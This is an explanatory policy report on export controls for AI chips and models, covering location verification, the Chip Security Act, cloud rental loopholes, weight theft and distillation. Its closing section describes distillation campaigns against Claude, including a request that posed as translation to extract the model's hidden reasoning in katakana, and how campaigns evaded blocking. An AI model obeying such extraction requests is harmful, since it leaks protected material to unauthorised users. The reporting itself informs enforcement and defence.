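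Fines on violators would fund the rewards, which would give informants a strong incentive to look for violations. Alvarez & Marsal give the maximum civil penalty as about $374,000 per violation, but fines can also reach twice the value of a transaction. For a $250 million order, the maximum fine would be $500 million, of which the informant would receive $50 million to $150 million. A reward that large might well persuade an employee of a complicit operator to report the violation.

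However, the reward depends on BIS collecting a fine. If the only guilty party is a Malaysian company with no assets that American authorities can reach, the informant may get nothing. The scheme should work best when an American seller was involved or ignored the warning signs. Because the reward grows with the fine, an employee could also be tempted to wait while the violation gets bigger, although a colleague might report it first.

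Weak tips could also overwhelm BIS, which has few investigators. The 60-day requirement applies only to credible reports, but someone has to read every report to find the credible ones. Even so, a good tip is as useful as many random inspections, because an officer can learn from it which of hundreds of data centres to visit.

### Shared ledgers for trade documents

*Use Cases for Emerging Technologies to Strengthen Export Controls on Biological Items* (Brockmann and Héau, 2025) proposes recording end-user certificates on a distributed ledger, a shared record that is hard to alter. The paper is about biological equipment, but the certificates work the same way for servers. A national licensing authority would run the ledger, admit only users whose identity it had verified, and require exporters to exchange certificates through the ledger. The system would give each version of a document a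 time stamp and a code calculated from its contents. If a broker deleted the clause against re-export, the certificate would no longer match its code.

Like other ways of authenticating documents, a ledger would catch a forged or altered certificate but not a genuine one in which a complicit operator has made false statements. Brockmann and Héau acknowledge that a ledger can't stop somebody from submitting a false document, though it would preserve evidence of who did so. That evidence could help prosecutors establish liability.

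The licensing authority would have to pay for the system, and exporters and buyers would have to connect to it. Brockmann and Héau cite TradeLens, a ledger for shipping companies created by Maersk and IBM, as one of several ledger projects that failed for lack of participation, incentives or institutional support. A government could require its own exporters to take part, but a Malaysian data centre or freight company would join only if the sale was worth the effort. If one trusted authority runs the ledger anyway, an ordinary database with digital signatures might provide most of the benefits more cheaply.

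### Duties that begin with a government notice

Under the United Kingdom's Sanctions End-Use Controls, in force since 13 May 2026, the government can notify an exporter that particular goods risk being diverted to a sanctioned destination. The exporter then needs a licence to ship them, and shipping without one is a crime. Wikborg Rein's *Export controls alert* (2026) explains that the government could previously warn an exporter, who could still decide to ship.

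The exporter bears the cost of the delay or lost sale, and may face a financial penalty even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. The government decides which shipments are risky, and it earns nothing from the sale, so it has less reason than a salesperson to overlook a suspicious customer. But the licensing duty begins only when officials know enough to send a notice. The alleged scheme in the Super Micro case depended on false records that made Company-1 look like an ordinary customer, and a government that believed those records would have had no reason to send a notice.

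The British controls would also not cover the Kuala Lumpur order if the servers were going to China. They cover goods not on the UK's control lists only when the goods are going to destinations under certain UK trade sanctions, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. China is not one of them, although the government names both China and Malaysia among 13 countries through which goods may reach Russia.

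Measures like these move work from governments to companies, which then need more guidance, but in the United States they may be getting less. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training and outreach have slowed as penalties have risen, and Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also finds the Commerce Department engaging less with industry. A large server maker can hire lawyers to make up for this, but a small reseller may not be able to. A British exporter that becomes suspicious before the government does can refuse the sale, but it can't ask for a ruling by applying for a licence under the new controls, because the sanctions office currently accepts applications only from companies it has notified.

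## Can a chip's location be verified from a distance?

An exporter can remotely check roughly where a working AI chip is by timing its reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald rate both this method, called delay-based location verification, and on-site inspections as highly effective, but only inspections as invasive. They class the method as novel because nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

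Satellite positioning can't reliably verify a chip's location, because GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre and people can fake them, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025).

### Timing a signed reply

Most proposals for AI chips build on IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024. A later, unsigned outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, sets out the procedure in more detail. Its core is a short exchange:

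1. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a challenge (in practice a fresh random number) and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends back the result.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks that the signature belongs to that particular chip.

The signed reply is a form of attestation, by which a chip proves its identity. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Most AI processors can't manage an internet connection, so an ordinary processor in the same server relays the messages. According to the anonymous outline, this processor must not be able to copy the key or sign anything itself.

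Attestation would have exposed the replica servers in the Super Micro case, because a server without a working chip can't sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that inspectors also use it on site to verify the labels.

The time on the clock sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark:

distance ≤ signal speed × (round-trip time − known processing time) ÷ 2

Dividing by two accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Internet traffic mostly runs through glass fibre, where signals typically travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, according to *geoAR* (2026), a draft from the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. At that speed, the limit falls to 1,000 kilometres. If the chip always needs at least 1 millisecond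 to sign, the operator can subtract that time, which lowers the limit to 900 kilometres.

The vacuum figure is valid for any medium, while the fibre figure is tighter but assumes the signal travels only through fibre. In fibre, each millisecond of delay the operator can't account for adds 100 kilometres to the limit.

### Several landmarks and a slow internet

A reply to one landmark places a chip within a circle, and a reply to a second narrows its location to where the two circles overlap. Suppose the 8,000 processors from the earlier example really are in Kuala Lumpur. A landmark in Singapore, about 310 kilometres away, gets a reply from one of them after 6 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 600 kilometres. That rules out China but not Singapore. A landmark in Penang, in northern Malaysia, gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 500 kilometres and rules out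 Singapore, almost 600 kilometres from Penang. The overlap covers much of peninsular Malaysia and a strip of Sumatra.

The limits are loose because the internet is slower than the formula assumes. A signal on a straight fibre from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur and back would take about 3 milliseconds. If the cable runs 500 kilometres and equipment adds 1 millisecond, the reply takes 6 milliseconds, and the limit is nearly double the true distance. Some internet providers even route domestic traffic through other countries.

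Operators can partly correct for this. The unsigned outline proposes that each landmark ping the chip about 20 times and keep the fastest result, because congestion only adds time. Landmarks would also ping one another, and because their positions are known, the results would show how delay relates to distance on real routes. The outline suggests setting a limit that about 95% of these measurements fall within.

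The calibrated limit is tighter, but about one reading in 20 would put the chip closer to the landmark than it really is. The outline therefore recommends comparing readings over hours or days before flagging a chip. This removes temporary errors, but an unusually direct cable to the data centre would give the same misleading reading every time, so an investigator may also need to ask the internet provider about the route.

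The accuracy needed depends on the place. An error of 200 kilometres hardly matters in Kuala Lumpur, which is far from China, but could matter a great deal in Taiwan. The outline recommends extra landmarks around the Taiwan Strait and the border between the two Koreas. At the most difficult sites, it suggests adding authenticated satellite signals, which would require the owner to install an antenna.

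Cost does not look like a serious obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware (the software built into the chip) at less than $1 million and the cost of landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the range as 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Brass and Aarne for a much lower total of under $1 million over several years, with "several dozen" landmarks. At $25,000 each, 40 landmarks would cost $1 million in one year, so the lower figure seems optimistic unless operators can rent cheaper servers. But even $12.5 million is only 5% of the price of the Kuala Lumpur order.

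### What a reply cannot show

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence". A fast reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one shows very little, because a chip in Shenzhen and a chip in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection can both take 30 milliseconds. The method is therefore good at confirming that chips are where they should be, but poor at proving that a particular chip is in China. It mainly gives BIS a list of chips whose locations remain unconfirmed.

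A capable adversary might interfere with the network, the landmarks or the chip, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend using the method as a first filter, followed by video or on-site inspections where something looks wrong.

The method also requires the chip to have power and a network connection. It can't track a chip in a crate, on a ship or in a warehouse, and most of the known smuggling happened at those stages. If the Super Micro charges are right, many of Company-1's servers may never have gone online in Southeast Asia.

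A chip's failure to respond can be informative, though. Suppose a rule required new chips to respond to a landmark within 60 days of delivery. Thousands of Company-1's processors would have missed the deadline, well before the audit at which the defendants allegedly used replicas. Some honest buyers would miss it too, because their building was unfinished or had no power yet, but the one BIS officer who covers all of Southeast Asia and Australasia would still have a much better idea of where to go first.

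A chip's reply to a location check also does not show who is using the chip, or for what. The reply is the same whether the customer is a Malaysian bank or a Chinese company renting the chip over the internet, and it would not change if the owner sold the whole data centre. Location verification tests whether a chip is in the wrong place. It does not directly test for the two parts of diversion, the wrong user and the wrong use, although in most smuggling cases the wrong place is a good sign of the wrong user.

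### Tests on real chips

Researchers have built a prototype for Nvidia's H100. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary" but successful, and Transformer reports that it used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as landmarks. Neither gives a figure for its accuracy, so the prototype shows that an H100 can take part in the exchange but not how precisely the exchange can locate it.

The accuracy figure that supporters usually quote, about 100 kilometres, comes from tests on ordinary internet computers. The unsigned outline cites a 2022 study that reached it in Europe with 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study, *BFT-PoLoc*, that did about as well in the United States with 450. *BFT-PoLoc* claims accuracy within 100 kilometres only "for a large fraction of the area". Europe and the United States have some of the world's densest networks, so results could be noticeably worse in the parts of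 Southeast Asia where smuggling is a concern. The outline says accuracy there needs testing.

The best evidence from AI chips comes from rented cloud processors. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports a limit of 79 kilometres for a B200 with many landmarks nearby, and 298 kilometres for an older V100 whose nearest reliable landmark was farther away. The test identified each processor by its physical quirks instead of a secret key, an approach that *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) also explores. This could be useful where a cloud customer has no access to the chip's attestation features. The results are encouraging for telling which side of most borders a chip is on, but the operators of the host computers had no reason to resist the test.

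### Nvidia's monitoring software

Nvidia has built a form of location verification into Fleet Intelligence, a tool it announced in December 2025 that lets data centre owners monitor how their processors are performing. According to *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, the software times communication with Nvidia's own servers and estimates location about as well as other internet services. Nvidia planned to publish the code so that outside researchers could examine it. Avellar and Grunewald add that the location feature was to appear first on Blackwell chips.

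That is enough to tell an owner which country a chip is in. It is much less useful against smugglers because, as TechInformed reports, the software is optional and the customer installs it. A company that had just moved 1,000 servers to Shanghai would not install it. The tool could still help an honest cloud company show a regulator that its chips had not moved, and it weakens the argument that Nvidia would have to invent something new.

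### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version within a week. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Bill Huizenga, its Republican sponsor in the House, then drafted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The details here come from that amendment, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. Negotiators may have changed some of them since.

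The amendment covers AI chips for data centres, and servers containing them, when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers them abroad. Each would need a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to verify whether the product has gone illegally to China or another country of concern. The Commerce Department could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
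- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps control of the chips or from another body the department considers reliable;
- pings from a trusted landmark server;
- any other method, or mixture of methods, that can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The "attestations" in the amendment are assurances from a company and involve no cryptography. An American cloud company running its own data centre in Malaysia might never have to answer a ping. The department could also set stricter requirements for some regions and buyers, for example by requiring a new Malaysian start-up to answer pings.

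| Step | Deadline | Latest date if the bill becomes law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress recommending mechanisms | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Final rule and requirement for exports | One year | 31 December 2027 |
| First report on stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Requirement to use them, if the department wants one | Two years after that assessment | About the end of 2030 |

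The reporting duty is weaker than summaries of the bill might suggest, because the bill says only that the final rule "may" require companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still in a permitted place, or when there are signs of tampering, after a reasonable time for repairs. The department "may" also keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user. BIS could use it to notice that two data centres had reported the same chip. Without a register or a duty to report, people outside the company might never learn of a failed ping.

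With 30 days' notice to Congress, the department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and other conditions applied. The text also makes clear that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, geofencing (which disables a chip outside a set area) or physical changes to hardware, though it stops short of banning any of them.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the March version for allowing a full year and for asking for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, which would be harder to prepare for. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point about audits is a good one, since the Super Micro defendants allegedly had time to stage replicas before an audit. The department could fix this by requiring audits at short notice in its regulations. A later change in wording seems more important.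 The requirement applied "to the maximum extent practicable" in the March version, but in the June version it applied to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations, so a department that didn't want pings could recommend something else.

Whatever the department chooses, the rule would do little about chips already smuggled into China. It applies when a chip is exported or changes hands abroad, and anyone holding a smuggled chip is unlikely to install a firmware update that reports its location.

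### The December 2026 defence bill

On 8 December 2026, House Republicans released the final text of the defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bill contains three export-control measures: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act.

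The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-calibre chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The immediate effect would be small, because Chinese buyers already had little hope of a licence for a B200. More importantly, the administration could no longer relax the policy by itself, as it did with the H20 and the H200. The MATCH Act would press American allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. According to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), negotiators softened it, but it would still stop exports of several important tools. The official says the bill also requires a licence rule for remote access to AI chips.

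As of 9 December, the House had not voted, and The Business Times expected Congress to pass the measures within days. The Megaspeed affair has helped the measures progress a lot. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful campaign to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from that year's defence bill. This time Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three bills shortly before Jensen Huang testified there.

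### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, recalls that in technical discussions the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from *MIT Technology Review*.

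Foster's account is second-hand, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's questions. He is a former physicist who has designed chips, so he is better placed than most politicians to judge the answer. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with him that the technology was readily available. According to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had already acknowledged in 2025 that it could develop a system to transmit "limited telemetry", including location.

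The two positions are partly compatible. Nvidia can evidently make a chip respond to a timed challenge, and the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own product make it hard to call the method "infeasible". The whole system can still fairly be called "untested", because nobody has published a test on thousands of exported chips in countries with poor networks and with reluctant owners.

Critics of the original bill also objected to its 180-day deadline, because major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. That objection is now much weaker, because the June text allows a year and doesn't direct the department to require any change to hardware. Transformer also cites an IAPS estimate that the update could take as little as six months.

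### Security, privacy and foreign customers

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that the chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its products had any backdoor and said there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", according to the Taipei Times (2025). But the following week, Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips to improve location tracking.

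A ping measures time, and the signed reply contains nothing about what the customer is computing. Some critics compare location verification to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government proposal that would have given officials a way into encrypted communications, but the comparison is weak if it refers to data. The location is also approximate, though much more precise if a landmark is very close. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private version, in which the chip measures the delay itself and then confirms only that it is in a permitted area.

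The comparison is stronger as a concern about future requirements. Foster plans to introduce another bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A foreign government that accepts location checks may reasonably ask whether an American agency will later be able to turn off its data centres. Any new firmware could also contain mistakes that hackers exploit, but the June text requires the department to study this risk only when it considers stronger mechanisms.

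If buyers distrust the chips, some may turn to Huawei, though its chips are less capable and in short supply, which limits this risk for now. Exporters may also benefit, since under the June text the department would consider whether it could loosen export rules for countries where the chips have such mechanisms. The operator of a Malaysian data centre, for example, might well prefer answering a daily ping to waiting months for a licence.

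Companies on both sides of the argument have a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia and the other members of the Semiconductor Industry Association earn money from chip exports. On the other side, ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls* praises the bill as a solution to smuggling, and GeoComply sells location checks and markets them for export controls. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, also campaigns for the bill and dismisses calls for more study as "a delay tactic". A public trial would be more persuasive than any of these groups. BIS could time chips at known sites in several Asian countries and publish the errors, and the bill's first 210 days would leave enough time to do this.

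## Can diversion be traced when nothing is shipped?

Investigators can often trace rented computing power because data centre operators need to know whom to bill. AI models are harder to trace. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing from anyone's stock, and whoever has the copy can make more.

### Chips that never leave the data centre

A Chinese company that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's B200 chips can rent them instead. It sends its programs and data over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia, and receives the results the same way. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). He called remote access a feature of the previous policy and denied that it was a loophole.

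That fairly describes the law before November 2026. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) explains that US rules controlled exports of chips, and renting out a chip did not count as an export. BIS could attach conditions on remote use when it licensed chips for foreign data centres, but it rarely did. Operators still had to keep out sanctioned customers, and BIS warned in May 2025 that training a model for certain military or weapons purposes could require a licence. Neither restriction applied to a Shanghai start-up with an ordinary commercial purpose.

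The Diversion Analysis Framework (DAF) lists rental to an unauthorised user as a method of diversion, which closely matches this case. A police officer who rents a service pistol to a robber overnight has diverted it, even if the pistol is back in the armoury by morning and the count is correct. Cloud rental is similar in practice, but for years it did not count as diversion because it broke no law. An inspector who counted the servers or timed the chips' replies would have found nothing wrong.

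The known deals are large. In November 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. A month later the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200s. Tan also reports that at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries.

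Company filings revealed another deal without anyone having to inspect a data centre. Nscale, a British cloud company preparing to sell shares in the United States, earned 73% of its 2025 revenue from a customer in Singapore called Spring. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, identifies Spring as a subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. The arrangement gave ByteDance the use of more than 2,000 B200s in Norway.

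Renting probably gives Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does. ChinaTalk's estimates imply that they rented roughly 1 million H100-equivalents abroad, over twice its total for smuggled chips. Most of the rented chips are in third countries. About 13% are in American data centres, according to a December 2026 report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, cited by Rogelberg. The Center attributes most of that share to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. The Center's range is 10,000 to 200,000, so the figure is little more than an order-of-magnitude estimate. Some of those chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%, rather than a Chinese AI laboratory.

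### What the November rule leaves open

The BIS rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for many of these rentals, but only outside the United States. Its threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 330 B200s at roughly 36,000 units each. INF Tech's reported rental is about seven times the threshold and Tencent's is 45 times. If those arrangements continue without a licence after 17 February 2027, they will legally be diversion, even with the same chips and customers.

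The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, and a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs to know who its customer is and what the customer is doing. Tan notes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor their users' work, although they are technically able to.

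Customers might also stay below the threshold. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could therefore rent 300 B200s from each of ten unconnected operators that have no other Chinese customers. It would have 3,000 chips, and none of the operators would need a licence. Scattered chips are poorly suited to training one very large model, but they work well for running finished ones. A customer could also rent through a shell company and disguise where it connects from.

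Even so, a rental leaves better evidence than a smuggled server. It produces a contract, regular payments and, if the operator follows Morrison Foerster's advice, a log of who used the chips, when and from where. A five-year rental keeps generating payment records for five years, whereas a smuggler can destroy the shipping papers after one journey. The main problem for investigators is getting the operator's records, especially if the operator earns most of its revenue from the suspected customer.

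Data centres inside the United States fall outside the rule because a sale to a company operating there is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Remote Access Security Act would change this by extending export controls to remote access. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it had not passed the Senate by mid-November, when International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve capacity. The December defence bill reportedly requires a licence rule for remote access as well.

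A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). In December Senator Tom Cotton pressed Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to cover American data centres too, according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms*. Cotton probably wrote to Bessent because the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the November rule. This was unusual, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes an expert who had never seen another BIS rule that BIS did not write.

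The argument for closing the American route is that restricting only foreign data centres encourages Chinese customers to move to American ones. But renting in the United States has some advantages for the US government. Surveillance law lets it collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and it can cut off a rented chip much more easily than a smuggled one. Tan suggests that fear of surveillance is the most likely reason Chinese companies have preferred third countries. If so, the 13% is perhaps the least worrying part of the total.

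### What changes when the item is a file

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A model with 1 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model.

A stock-take can reveal that a rifle has been stolen, but not that an AI model's weights have been copied, because the original stays where it was. The developer can go on selling access to the model without noticing the theft, so the developer has to detect the copying as it happens, for example by noticing an unusual amount of data leaving a server.

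Copying also undermines the usual method of tracing, which relies on a rifle having one holder at a time. Suppose a developer gives identical weights to five cloud companies, and a copy appears on a file-sharing site. All five companies still have their copies, and investigators can't tell from the leaked copy which company it came from. Finding the leaker would not undo the leak either, because deleting one copy of a model has no effect on the others, whereas police can end a rifle's diversion by seizing it.

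In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, somebody posted a link to a copy on the message board 4chan, and the model was soon available to anyone. In the UNIDIR brief's terms, this was a potential change in "effective control", but an odd one, because Meta still had the model but no longer had exclusive control of it.

### Four ways a model reaches the wrong user

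Stealing a model's weights is the route most like robbing a depot. An outsider breaks into the developer's network, or an employee or licensed partner copies the weights. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, listed 38 ways an attacker might do this, from bribing staff to exploiting software flaws. The thief gets the complete model and can run it without the developer's monitoring.

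Distillation means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. The distiller asks the model millions of questions through the ordinary paid service, saves the answers and trains its own model on them, without ever having access to the original model's weights. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but they object when a competitor does it against their terms of use.

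Resale gives people access to accounts they could not open themselves. American developers such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, do not offer their services in China. Grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations" open accounts elsewhere and pass on Chinese customers' requests. The developer sees only the proxy's account, much as a server maker sees only a straw purchaser. Resale can also supply data for distillation. If a transfer station's operator keeps its customers' exchanges and sells them, a laboratory can train on the answers without sending any questions itself.

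The last route starts with a model the developer has published for anyone to download. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a version of Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company said the use was unauthorised. But Meta could not prevent it, because the researchers could run the model on their own computers without further contact with the company.

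Surveillance software presents a similar problem. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI examined facial recognition, which is used to unlock phones and by police to search crowds for suspects. They found that states are often unwilling to control technology common in civilian products, and that controls on software are hard to enforce because it can be sent electronically.

### When export controls apply to a model

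In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains how the existing multilateral rules apply to algorithms, training data and trained models. These can be controlled without being named on a control list, because the lists also cover "software" and "technology" connected with listed items, with a different test for each category.

Software is controlled if a list specifically describes it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means the specific information needed for one of those purposes, and can include formulae, models and technical data. Technology is controlled only if it is "required" for the listed item to reach or exceed the performance for which it is listed.

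Consider a guided missile that recognises armoured vehicles in infrared images:

- **The learning algorithm** would probably be free of controls. Developers use the same basic methods for medical scans and photo libraries, so it isn't "required" for the missile in particular.
- **The training data** might need a licence if somebody collected and labelled the images for the missile's guidance system.
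- **The trained model** would probably count as specially designed software once engineers had built it for the missile.
- **A general image model** that the engineers used as a starting point would probably remain uncontrolled, although their modified version might not.

Brockmann recommends looking for this growing intention at each stage of development. The approach works best for arms manufacturers, because many of them prepare their own data for one product, and less well for models that developers design to be useful for almost everything. Governments also interpret "specially designed" differently, so the same file could need a licence in one country and not in another.

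Both categories generally exempt anything "in the public domain", and technology controls also exempt basic scientific research. The public-domain exemption makes sense for textbooks but is strange for models, because a company might need a licence to send a specialised model to one foreign customer, yet anyone can pass the model on without one once it is public.

Catch-all controls apply to unlisted models if they are destined for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. China is not under a UN arms embargo, so a general-purpose model for a Chinese army logistics office would not need a licence under these controls. The United States has broader military end-use rules.

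Enforcement is difficult even when the law is clear. Export authorities normally learn about a shipment from customs papers, but sending a model electronically is an intangible transfer and produces none. Brockmann says authorities have to rely on methods such as specialised audits, in which investigators use digital forensics to find out what a company sent. An auditor could examine server logs, email and access permissions for signs that a foreign partner downloaded a controlled model. This only works if the company kept its records, and some companies and researchers don't realise that they are exporters.

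Brockmann suggests that governments publish clearer guidance on the two tests, add particularly sensitive systems such as facial recognition to the lists, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations. New list entries would need broad agreement among supplier states, which is hard to reach while Russia is blocking additions.

### The American control on model weights

The United States briefly had an export control specifically for model weights. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and applied to closed models, whose weights are not published, if they were trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains that exporters would have needed permission to send such weights to many countries, but companies based in the United States and certain allied countries were exempt for most destinations. The rule also covered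 some models trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

The control exempted published weights and those of closed models less powerful than the best published ones. The second exemption was logical, since nobody gains much by stealing a model worse than one they can download, but it meant that other developers, including foreign competitors, could narrow the control by publishing better models. If a Chinese company had published a model better than an American closed one, the American weights would no longer have needed a licence.

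Another weakness of the threshold was that it measured the computing power used in training, and distillation can produce similar abilities with much less. A distilled copy of a controlled model could easily have fallen below 10^26 operations.

None of this was tested in practice, because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule. The rule's repeal in November 2026 removed the classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes. Weights can still need a licence under the general tests or a catch-all control, but the American list no longer has an entry specifically for them.

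### What developers have disclosed about distillation

Suspected distillation is easier for a developer to trace than the loss of its weights, because the distiller had to use the developer's service and left a record of every request. Most of the detailed public figures on distillation come from Anthropic.

| Disclosure | Attributed to | Exchanges | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
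| June 2026, covering April to June | Operators affiliated with Alibaba | 28.8 million | Nearly 25,000 |
| September 2026, covering May to July | Alibaba | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 |

The first row comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of the exchanges in that row, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000. Hoefer's *28.8 Million Queries* (2026) describes the second disclosure, which Anthropic made to the Senate Banking Committee. The Alibaba figures in the last row appear in The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

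The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added together. Either the activity grew very quickly or Anthropic later attributed more of its traffic to Alibaba. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that Anthropic counted almost 200 million exchanges in total across five campaigns. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) counts seven laboratories.

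Some requests were designed to extract the model's reasoning, which is more useful for training than an answer alone. Anthropic normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. Syzov quotes one request that asked Claude to act as a translator and write its earlier "working memory" in Japanese, using only the katakana script. An ordinary customer would have little reason to ask for this.

Volume is another clue. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day. If 3,500 accounts shared them equally, each sent about 860, or one every 100 seconds, day and night. That rate is high for a person but not for a software company running automated coding tools, so flagging accounts by volume alone would also catch some honest customers.

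Anthropic said in February that it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them, sometimes with corroboration from other companies. This is good evidence that the accounts were connected to one another. Outsiders can't examine the logs, so the link to a particular laboratory is harder for them to assess. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the accusation, because it competes with these laboratories.

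The US government supports the broad claim. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies say these companies took billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The companies allegedly spread requests across several providers, switched automatically when one blocked them, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share.

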